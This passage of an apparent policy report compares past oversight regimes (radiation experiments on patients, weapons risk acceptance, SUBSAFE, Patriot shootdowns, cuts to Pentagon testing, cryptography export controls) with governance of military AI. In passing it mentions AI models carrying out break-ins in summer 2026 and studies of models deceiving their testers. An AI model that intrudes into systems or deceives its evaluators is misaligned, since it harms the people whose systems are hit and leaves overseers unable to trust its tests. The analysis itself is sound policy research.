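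The last experiments in this series took place at the University of Cincinnati. From 1960 to 1971, the radiologist Eugene Saenger gave about 90 cancer patients whole-body or partial-body radiation, while the Pentagon paid for research on the effects. Saenger's team presented the radiation to patients as treatment. According to The New York Review of Books, an association of the university's junior faculty charged that the main purpose was "to study radiation injury for the DOD" and that the radiation was a major cause of the patients' deaths. A professional body of radiologists cleared Saenger.

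The two sides disagreed about whether the radiation was mainly treatment, and the Advisory Committee called the benefit of such treatment debatable. That uncertainty made consent more important, since a patient might reasonably have refused a doubtful treatment after learning that the Pentagon wanted the data. Classification explains less here than in the plutonium case, because the main problem was that a rule written for soldiers did not cover patients.

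### Whether the standards of the time excuse it

Defenders of the experiments point out that medical ethics were different then, and the committee accepted much of this. In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors commonly experimented on patients without telling them, even when the patients could not benefit. A 1946 letter described the California injections as "not divergent from the normal experimental method in the hospital".

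The committee judged the experiments against three standards: basic moral principles that apply in any period, the government's own policies at the time, and the professional ethics of the time. It found the injections unethical, with the possible exception of the polonium study, because the doctors had deceived people and used them merely as a means to other people's ends. National security might have justified hiding the name of a classified substance, but it did not require injecting people without their knowledge. Members of the public had even written to the Atomic Energy Commission to volunteer for radiation research. One committee member disagreed with the majority's reading of the evidence on consent.

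The appeal to custom is more persuasive as an argument that secrecy was not the only reason these doctors ignored consent, since doctors in open civilian hospitals ignored it too. But secrecy did make the failures harder to correct. The Advisory Committee found, in its chapter on secrecy, that officials had debated the rules for human research out of public view and had done little to distribute the commission's 1947 requirements, even to its own researchers. Agencies also often failed to keep records that would later let people find out what had happened to them. Patients and their families could not sue over an experiment they had never heard of, and doctors elsewhere could not criticize it.

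However, the committee found very few cases after about 1950 in which officials had classified the existence of radiation research on people, so the classified consent rules were more secret than most of the experiments they were supposed to govern.

### What Clinton required in 1997

In 1995 agencies could still conduct secret research on people if they followed the Common Rule, the 1991 policy on human subjects that many federal agencies share. The committee wanted stronger protections. Clinton responded with a memorandum of 27 March 1997, which the Federal Register published as *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997). He ordered agencies to propose these changes to the Common Rule for classified projects:

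- Agencies may not waive informed consent.
- Review boards may not use the faster procedure that the Common Rule allows for some studies.
- Researchers must tell subjects that the project is classified and explain what that means.
- Researchers must name the agency that sponsors the work. The agency's head can make an exception only if naming it could compromise intelligence sources or methods and the research poses no more than minimal risk.
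- Each review board must have a member from outside government with a security clearance.
- Any board member who opposes a project that the majority has approved can appeal to the agency's head, and then to the White House science director. The director can decide the case or appoint a new board of cleared people from outside government.
- The board must decide whether subjects need to see classified information before they can give valid consent.

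Clinton also asked for public comment on whether classified research should keep the Common Rule's exemptions. He required agency heads to personally approve each classified project. Agencies had to report the number of projects and subjects every year, and the science director had to publish the totals. Agencies had one year to issue final rules, and after that they could not conduct classified human research without final rules in place.

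The committee had asked for more independent review, with a panel of cleared experts and citizens, all from outside government, approving every classified project. Clinton required only one outsider on an ordinary board, with a right of appeal. He introduced the memorandum as requiring permanent records, but none of its numbered orders mentions them. The memorandum also gave research subjects no right to sue an agency that ignored it.

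The government only partly implemented the memorandum. Health officials excluded classified research from the faster review procedure in 1998, but the agencies never wrote the other changes into the Common Rule. The Pentagon instead put several of those changes into its internal rules, which a later defence secretary can change without the other agencies. The *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000* would have legally required review-board approval of classified research, but Congress did not pass it.

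The agencies added a consent requirement as a safeguard and kept it secret from the start, much as the White House did with its AI rulebook in August 2026. Contractors could drop the consent requirement, and officials could use it to decide what to conceal. Findings were not published where publication might embarrass the government, although plutonium workers still benefited from the results. Outside review came last, and Clinton's version depended on one cleared member who was willing to object.

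## Weapons buying: independent testing and accepted risk

The Pentagon's main safety rule for buying weapons is public, unlike the early consent rules for experiments on people. It requires an official to sign to accept the risk from every known hazard before anyone is exposed to it. But the programme manager, who is responsible for a weapon's cost, schedule and performance, also runs the search for its hazards. This gives the manager a conflict of interest, so it matters a great deal whether anyone else can stop the programme.

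### Signing for a risk

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) requires engineers to list what could go wrong with a weapon and give each hazard a severity and a probability. A hazard is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable a person totally and permanently, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. It is Marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work or cost at least $100,000, and anything smaller is Negligible. Catastrophic is the highest category, so a hazard that could kill one mechanic gets the same severity label as one that could kill thousands of people.

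The probability levels run from Frequent down to Improbable. A sixth level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard is gone, and no amount of training or warning can earn it. Severity and probability together give the risk level:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
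| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose a faulty valve in an armoured vehicle could start a fire that kills a crew member. Engineers judge this Remote, meaning unlikely but possible in the life of one vehicle. Under the previous version of the standard, Remote meant a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand, according to slides from NDIA, a defence industry association. If the chance is one in 10,000 per vehicle and the Army buys 2,000 vehicles, it should expect 2,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.2 fatal fires, and the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent.

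Catastrophic and Remote make a Serious risk. Under the Pentagon's acquisition instructions, a High risk goes to the service's acquisition executive, usually an assistant secretary. A Serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, a general, admiral or senior civilian who supervises a group of related programmes. The programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. So the programme executive officer must sign for the valve, and a representative of the vehicle's users, of equal rank, must formally agree first. (In November 2025 the Pentagon began replacing these officers with "portfolio acquisition executives".)

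The categories are broad. For the same fleet, a Remote probability could mean anywhere from 0.002 to two expected fatal fires, and the same officer would accept the risk at either end. If the engineers put the probability just below one in a million, the risk drops to Medium and the programme manager can accept it, so a manager who is behind schedule has a reason to favour the lower estimate. The boundaries also lack a deep justification. According to the NDIA slides, a committee chose them, and the figure of one in a million came from munitions work and seemed out of reach.

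The standard has no upper limit on risk. It defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so an official with the right authority can accept even a High risk. The nuclear weapon design rules are stricter here because they set numerical limits. The Pentagon's standard does provide a named decision-maker and a record that the government keeps for the life of the weapon.

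Engineers cannot estimate software's chance of failure from past breakdowns, as they can for a valve, so they rate how much control the software has instead. If it could kill someone and nobody would have time to intervene, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. A programme that skips this work must record a High risk, and the manager then decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. This scheme fits AI models badly, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and reading the code that runs them reveals little about what the model will do. Under the safety standard alone, an official could accept the High risk and field the model, although a separate directive covers autonomous weapons.

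### Submarines after Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best guess at the cause. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, workers inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on the condition that the inspection did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent of those inspected were substandard, which suggests the submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

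The Navy believes at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up. Inspectors had found the warning sign, but the schedule took priority over checking the remaining joints.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme that covers only whether a submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding. The Navy will not certify work, however good, without what it calls objective quality evidence, such as signed weld records and pressure test results.

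SUBSAFE also splits the authority that a programme manager might otherwise hold alone. The manager handles cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides whether to allow exceptions, so a manager who is running late can't waive a requirement to save time. A third office audits the work. All three take part in certification, and any of them can halt it until someone resolves the problem.

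Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the forty years after Thresher it lost one, compared with about 13 at the old rate. That submarine, USS Scorpion, sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE certified. The Navy had never lost a certified submarine when Sullivan testified. SUBSAFE probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since submarines changed enormously after 1915. Sullivan was also describing a programme he helped to run.

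The programme did slip in the mid-1980s, when auditors found discrepancies and a senior review group concluded that success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had set up the independent audit office in 1985 to tighten compliance. It also makes staff listen every year to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and many designers and senior managers go on sea trials themselves. People who can change the rules are therefore close to the danger, as they were at Los Alamos after the criticality deaths. SUBSAFE's auditors belong to the Navy, and the submarine force is one of the more secretive parts of the American military. A safety check can therefore work without outside evaluators if the people doing it have the power to stop work.

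### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, investigated Patriot's performance and published a summary, but the full report stayed classified. Patriot was used mainly to stop ballistic missiles, and the board called it "a substantial success" at that. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage.

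In both shootdowns the Patriot system mistook an aircraft for a missile. One safeguard against this, a radio system called Mode IV that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves, "performed very poorly". The board was not surprised, because Mode IV had also done badly in many training exercises. But the board could not work out why the problem had never attracted enough support to be fixed properly. Communications were also poor, so a battery could be "very much alone", with little information from other radars that might have corrected its mistake.

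The third problem was automation. The designers had built Patriot for heavy missile attacks, which would leave people little time to think, so it worked largely automatically and the Army trained operators to trust its software. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had nine enemy missiles to defend against. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the board estimated that there were millions of occasions on which a unit might observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million such occasions, and each carried a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, the batteries would still be expected to shoot down two friendly aircraft.

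In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon operational testing, asked why Patriot batteries were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky. He wanted much tighter rules of engagement if Patriot could not tell a plane from a missile. The board recommended fixing Mode IV and giving operators more control.

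Tests had already exposed the identification problem, so more testing alone would not have saved the aircrew. The people responsible for the batteries did not share the aircrew's risk the way a submarine's designers shared its crew's. Today's safety standard has a similar gap, because the representative who must agree to a Serious risk speaks only for the weapon's users, and those do not include a British pilot flying past an American battery.

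### The independent test office

The armed services want their new weapons to succeed, and for a long time nobody independent of them had the job of checking. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose head reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Warren's office (2026) traces the testing office's origins to rifle malfunctions in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create it.

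Hegseth shrank the office on 27 May 2025. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited it to 30 civilian and 15 military staff, put its senior civilian leaders on leave and ended its contractor support. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

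Sources give different figures for the office's size before the order. Military Times (2025) reported 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. A breakdown by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts in May 2025. All three report that the order cut the civilian posts to 30, a reduction of about two-thirds to three-quarters. By January 2026, GAO's breakdown showed 45 posts.

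The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some dropped off because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when the support contract stopped. They also thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The staff are well informed but have a stake in the matter, and GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes.

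Fast-track programmes are a particular weakness. The Pentagon has a quicker buying route called the middle tier of acquisition. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the office's list in February 2026, even though Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff worried that the services might choose this route to avoid testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes. AI systems bought quickly or in secret could also go without this oversight.

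The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the order saves, and will endanger troops. Nobody can check that forecast yet. Warren complained in her letter that by May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress a justification for the cuts or the required analysis of their effects. The 2026 defence act required the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

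By the end of July 2026 the office had also taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported at the end of August that members of Congress were demanding an explanation. Protecting secrets is a weak reason to withdraw unclassified reports. Congress can still ask the office for results, but the public has lost its easiest way to find out whether expensive weapons work.

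### When the manufacturer does not pay

The threat of a lawsuit gives makers of ordinary products a reason to find dangerous faults before their customers do, but that threat is weaker for weapons. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned in 1983 after a crash off Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure, and a jury awarded him $725,000.

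In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled, by 5 votes to 4, that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the contractor must have warned the government of any dangers it knew about but the government did not. The majority reasoned that choosing a military design involves trading safety against combat performance, which is the government's job, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government. The Court included the duty to warn because immunity might otherwise encourage contractors to keep quiet about risks.

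The ruling leaves some injured service members unable to sue either of the parties that decided on the design. *Feres v. United States* (1950) already barred them from suing the government over injuries that arise from their service, and the ruling can make the contractor immune too.

Immunity under *Boyle* is weaker for ordinary commercial goods. In the majority's example, the government orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outwards. The government did not choose that feature and has little interest in protecting it. By the same logic, an AI developer that sells the Pentagon its standard model would have a weaker defence than one that removes refusals because a government specification requires it. No Supreme Court ruling has applied *Boyle* to an AI model, so this is a guess about how the argument would go.

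Under indemnity, the injured person can still sue, but the government covers the contractor's losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorize agencies to change contracts in the interest of national defence without following the usual contract law. Agencies use it to promise to cover "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks that insurance does not. The promise excludes wilful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's senior managers, but it can cover ordinary carelessness.

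Some work might not happen unless the government promises to cover the losses, since no company can insure itself against a missile exploding over a town. This indemnity can also leave victims better off than if they had to seek compensation from a bankrupt manufacturer. But the company then has less money at stake when it decides how much to spend on safety. The government could compensate by inspecting more closely, as SUBSAFE does for submarines. If it covers the losses and also cuts back its testers, it weakens both the company's financial incentive to be safe and the independent check on its work.

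### Whether military AI gets a lower bar

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI is entering military use under weaker risk thresholds than other systems whose failure can kill. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought technical experts should measure a risk and society, through its institutions, should decide how much of it to tolerate. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people.

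Engineers now write such limits into design. For a protective system at the strictest "safety integrity level", the chance of failing when needed must be between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. At the loosest level it may be as high as one in ten. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that nobody has agreed on comparable numbers for AI. They say AI companies have filled the gap by testing models for general abilities and calling the result safety. A traditional safety case uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. A developer's claim that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" specifies neither an acceptable probability nor a setting. Talk of an arms race with China then makes caution seem like the greater danger.

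They support this with two main examples. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence. It tested the models' general capabilities and was then replaced by a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Israeli forces in Gaza used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when choosing targets, although such models were known to make mistakes in Arabic.

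Khlaaf and Myers West's point about context is persuasive. A model that does well on general tests may still mistranslate a threat or misidentify a vehicle, and Patriot did its main job well but still killed people in conditions its designers had not planned for. Their evidence that AI lacks a risk threshold is stronger than their evidence that it has a lower one than other weapons. They describe MIL-STD-882 as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, but the standard lets an official accept any level of risk. An AI system that often made lethal mistakes could comply if somebody assessed the risk honestly and an official with the required authority accepted it. Khlaaf and Myers West also don't compare the failure rate of any military AI system with a rate that another weapon had to meet.

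They also make the older system sound stricter and more democratic than it was. The Army went to war with Patriot although exercises had exposed its identification problem, and the limits on accidental nuclear explosions came from the chairman of a Pentagon committee, not from a public debate. The 2025 cuts to the test office affect tanks and aircraft as well as AI. If testing is getting weaker for all weapons, AI may be held to the same low standard as the rest.

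Khlaaf and Myers West are too dismissive of tests for dangerous abilities that they call speculative. The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 showed that at least some of these abilities are real. A military buyer needs the developer's pre-release tests, but they can't replace operational tests, which measure whether a model does its assigned job reliably under realistic conditions.

Weapons buyers have kept formal risk assessment, but the results mostly stay with the government and the contractor. After the loss of the submarine Thresher, the Navy added a strong right to say no, which has lasted for decades. Independent testing continues with far fewer people, and the office that does it has moved its findings out of public view. Liability gives companies a reason to follow the nine AI safety practices, though it isn't one of them, and the courts and Congress have removed much of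 it for weapons.

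## Cryptography: export controls and voluntary review of research

The government ran or paid for the weapons programs and experiments in the earlier precedents. In cryptography, it tried to control a technology that universities and companies were developing for civilian use. Until the 1970s the field belonged largely to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Then academics began to publish strong encryption methods, and companies began to sell them. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is a safety measure because it protects bank transfers and medical records from thieves. Controls that kept it from foreign governments could therefore leave ordinary people less safe.

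### What counts as an export

An export licence is official permission to send a controlled item, or technical information about it, to a foreign country or person. The State Department licenses weapons, which appear on the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department licenses many goods with both civilian and military uses. Armies, diplomats and spies had been the main users of advanced encryption, so the government put it on the Munitions List as "inherently military in character". Most of it was still on the list when the National Research Council published *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The NSA advised both departments on which encryption products to license.

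The arms rules also covered "technical data", even if unclassified. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) cites a court's remark that the basic principles of the diesel engine would count as technical data, because the arms list includes military trucks. A wilful violation could bring two years in prison.

Export law treats showing or explaining controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", like a shipment overseas. Under the rules the Ninth Circuit described in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a conversation or a look at the material could count. Officials could apply the same reasoning to an open scientific meeting, since foreigners might attend. In June 2026 the government used export law again in an order against two Anthropic models.

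### The NSA and academic papers

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, planned a symposium with several papers on cryptography. Some concerned public-key methods, which let two people communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that the speakers and the society could face prosecution under the arms export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that Meyer gave only a home address but worked for the NSA. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

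The symposium went ahead and the government prosecuted nobody. But Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student that the university, which would pay for a professor's legal defence, might not pay for the student's, so a faculty adviser presented the paper instead.

The government also used patent law. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the invention secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date and did not say how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

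In an internal memorandum of May 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arms rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. Stopping speech before publication is a "prior restraint", which American courts rarely allow. The memorandum did not bind the State Department, and the rules stayed in force.

Research funding gave the NSA another means of influence. In 1975 it claimed that it alone could fund cryptology research, but lawyers at the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science, found no basis for this. The foundation agreed to let the NSA review proposals but reserved the right to ignore unexplained objections. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA encryption, arguing that publishing the probable results would seriously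 harm national security. He suggested that both apply to the NSA for funding.

The foundation funded Adleman anyway. It required him to report any results that might need classifying and, if the foundation chose to review them, to delay publication for up to 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, thought these conditions unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received a grant in 1981, after MIT and the foundation negotiated different wording.

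### The voluntary review of 1981

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The NSA wanted a law that would make it a crime to publish certain cryptographic research without permission. The group refused to recommend compulsory review. Its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary, and they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

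The *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) described the scheme. The NSA would consult the professional societies and name the research areas in which it wanted to see manuscripts. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The NSA would return it promptly with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and explain them "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author and the journal could publish regardless of the outcome.

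Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one. That fear had some basis, since Pierce reports that the NSA threatened to enforce stricter laws when researchers would not cooperate.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce nevertheless argued in 1984 that the scheme had failed, quoting a book on the NSA that called the scheme "all but officially ignored". "Ignored" seems too strong for the early period, because 46 papers is a sizable number for a field that was publishing fewer than 100 a year. In 1996 the National Research Council wrote that the procedure was still in effect, that the NSA had requested only a few changes, and that there was no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research.

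The review seems to have become less important without anyone abolishing it. Wallerstein observed that it suited a field of a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, where problem papers were rare and a single agency had the expertise to spot them. It became less suitable as more researchers and companies took up cryptography. The NSA, which now also reviews frontier AI models, anticipated the problem and worried that a "blockbuster" paper would be published because the journals did not have to wait for its answer. Although the review worked well for papers of little concern to the NSA, it could not stop the publication of a very important one.

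### NSDD-189

The dispute soon spread beyond cryptography. In August 1982 the State, Commerce and Defense departments threatened to use the arms rules against a symposium on optical engineering in San Diego, and the organisers withdrew more than a hundred unclassified papers. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would harm national security by weakening American technology.

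President Reagan set a clearer rule in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on 21 September 1985. A White House statement that month gave the policy: "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security required the government to control a result, officials had to classify it and could no longer rely on vague warnings about unclassified work. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive "a milestone".

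The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) applies only to federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and it excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A federally funded university study of how AI models deceive their testers would probably qualify, but a company's private test results would not. In 1996, the Commerce Department wrote new export rules that exempted software that came from fundamental research, unless it was encryption software.

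### Export-grade encryption

A company that wanted to sell encryption abroad could make it weak enough to satisfy the government. In the mid-1990s the limit was usually a 40-bit key, a string of 40 ones and zeros. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 40 bits allow 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tries a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes, and on average it will find the right one in half that time.

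| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

Export versions of RSA used keys of up to 512 bits, but those were weak too. An RSA key contains a large number that is the product of two primes, and an attacker who finds the primes can break the key without trying every possible key. Researchers first did this for a 512-bit key in 1999.

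Early versions of the software that secures web connections included both strong and export-grade options. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and later versions of the standard dropped the weak options, but many servers kept accepting them. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *A Messy State of the Union* (2017). An attacker who controlled part of the network could intercept a browser's request for strong RSA encryption and ask the server for the export version instead. The server replied with a 512-bit key and a genuine signature. Because of a programming error, many browsers accepted this key although they had not asked for it. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the traffic.

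The researchers broke such keys within hours on rented computers. Servers often used the same key for days, so an attacker could break it in advance. One weak key belonged to the NSA's public website, and breaking it cost about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). This let the researchers insert content into the site but gave them no access to the agency's internal network.

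Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust accepted export-grade RSA. The share was 9.6 per cent among secure servers at the million most popular domain names. The larger figure needs caution because the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability*, gave a range of 5.2 to 36.7 per cent. He thought that most of the servers belonged to content delivery networks, companies that host copies of other people's sites. This may be why the share fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent within about a week, since a few companies could fix many servers at once.

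*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes a second attack from 2015, Logjam, which exploited a flaw in the standard itself rather than a browser error. Logjam targeted Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key using a large prime number that both know. Export-grade versions used primes of at most 512 bits, and about 92 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two primes. After a week of calculation for each prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. The attack worked against 8.4 per cent of secure sites among the top million, and 3.4 per cent of all secure servers with trusted certificates.

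These scans measured how many sites were exposed, and they don't show that criminals exploited the weakness. Careless programmers and server operators share the blame, since the export rules had changed 15 years earlier. But neither attack would have been possible if the software had never included a deliberately weak option. Adrian and colleagues write that the original designers meant the keys to be breakable only by the NSA. By 2015 a university team could break them, and the people at risk included Americans, whose encryption the export rules were never meant to weaken.

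### The government's case

Supporters of the controls could point to intelligence successes. Pierce lists the broken Japanese code that helped the US Navy win at Midway in 1942, and the NSA's early warning of Soviet missiles in Cuba. During arms talks in 1972, the NSA read confidential Soviet negotiating positions, which helped American diplomats secure a treaty limiting missile defences. Better Soviet encryption might have kept such information from the United States.

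Open research could lead a foreign government to adopt a code the NSA could not break, or to replace an existing code after a paper showed it was weak. It could also expose flaws in American codes. Governments keep their code machines for a long time. In 1982, some American equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030. Delaying the spread of a new method by even a few years could therefore be valuable. Export controls could work without stopping every determined buyer, as long as many foreign targets kept using the weak encryption that came with their software.

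The NSA's expertise could also make civilian encryption better. In the 1970s it advised on the Data Encryption Standard, a government standard based on an IBM design. The key shrank from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56 in the final one, and critics also suspected the NSA of planting a hidden weakness. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely. Although the shorter key weakened the standard, some of the NSA's other suggestions appear to have strengthened it against a kind of attack that few outsiders then knew about. The critics had no way to confirm that improvement.

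The controls did more harm as more people needed encryption. In 1979 American exports of cryptographic devices were worth only $1.8 million. But estimates of losses from electronic theft already ranged from $100 million to $3 billion a year, and Wallerstein acknowledged that too much secrecy could damage national security by leaving businesses exposed. Outsiders could count lost sales and weak servers but not the foreign messages that the NSA read because of the controls, so the benefits may have been larger than they appeared in the public debate.

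### How the controls loosened

The government first proposed a compromise in 1993, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while letting law enforcement recover a stored copy of the key. Almost every written comment opposed the idea, but the government adopted it in 1994 as a voluntary standard. In 1995 it drafted rules that would make it easier for companies to export software with keys of up to 64 bits if the software included a similar arrangement for recovering keys.

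American software companies complained that they were losing business to foreign suppliers, which the export rules did not bind. Congress had recommended in 1969 that officials consider whether foreigners could already get a product elsewhere. In December 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but encryption still did not get the usual exemption for software already available abroad. Vendors told the National Research Council that they had "considerable incentive to suppress any public expression of dissatisfaction" with the export rules, because the regulators decided on their licences.

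As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. Export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can reverse. Snuffle showed how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into an encryption method. Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish a paper about Snuffle, its source code and a set of instructions in English. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. It withdrew its claim over the paper in 1995, after he sued.

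The government argued that source code differs from other writing because it can control a computer. The NSA wanted officials to judge encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does". But the 1996 rules let a person print source code in a book without a licence while requiring one to put the same text on a disk or the internet.

A district judge ruled for Bernstein, and on 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express scientific ideas, so the licensing system was a prior restraint on speech. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific standard. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit no longer applied if they referred the case to the president, and no court could review a final refusal. The majority left open whether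 the Constitution protects object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly. Model weights resemble object code more than source code because people cannot read them to learn the ideas behind them. The court's reasoning may therefore not protect someone who publishes a model.

The ruling is also a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back. The district judge ended it in 2003, ruling that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new rules. Officials may have loosened the rules to avoid a final defeat or because of commercial pressure. The timing fits both explanations equally well,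 and both factors probably contributed.

Academic cryptographers kept most of their freedom to publish and to test other people's work, which is how they later found the FREAK and Logjam vulnerabilities. The NSA added a review before publication, under published rules. It kept many of its reasons secret, so outsiders could seldom judge whether a restriction did more good than harm. The main safeguard that companies dropped was strong encryption for foreign customers. They dropped it because the government would not readily license its export.

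## Government AI testing in the US and UK after the move from safety to security

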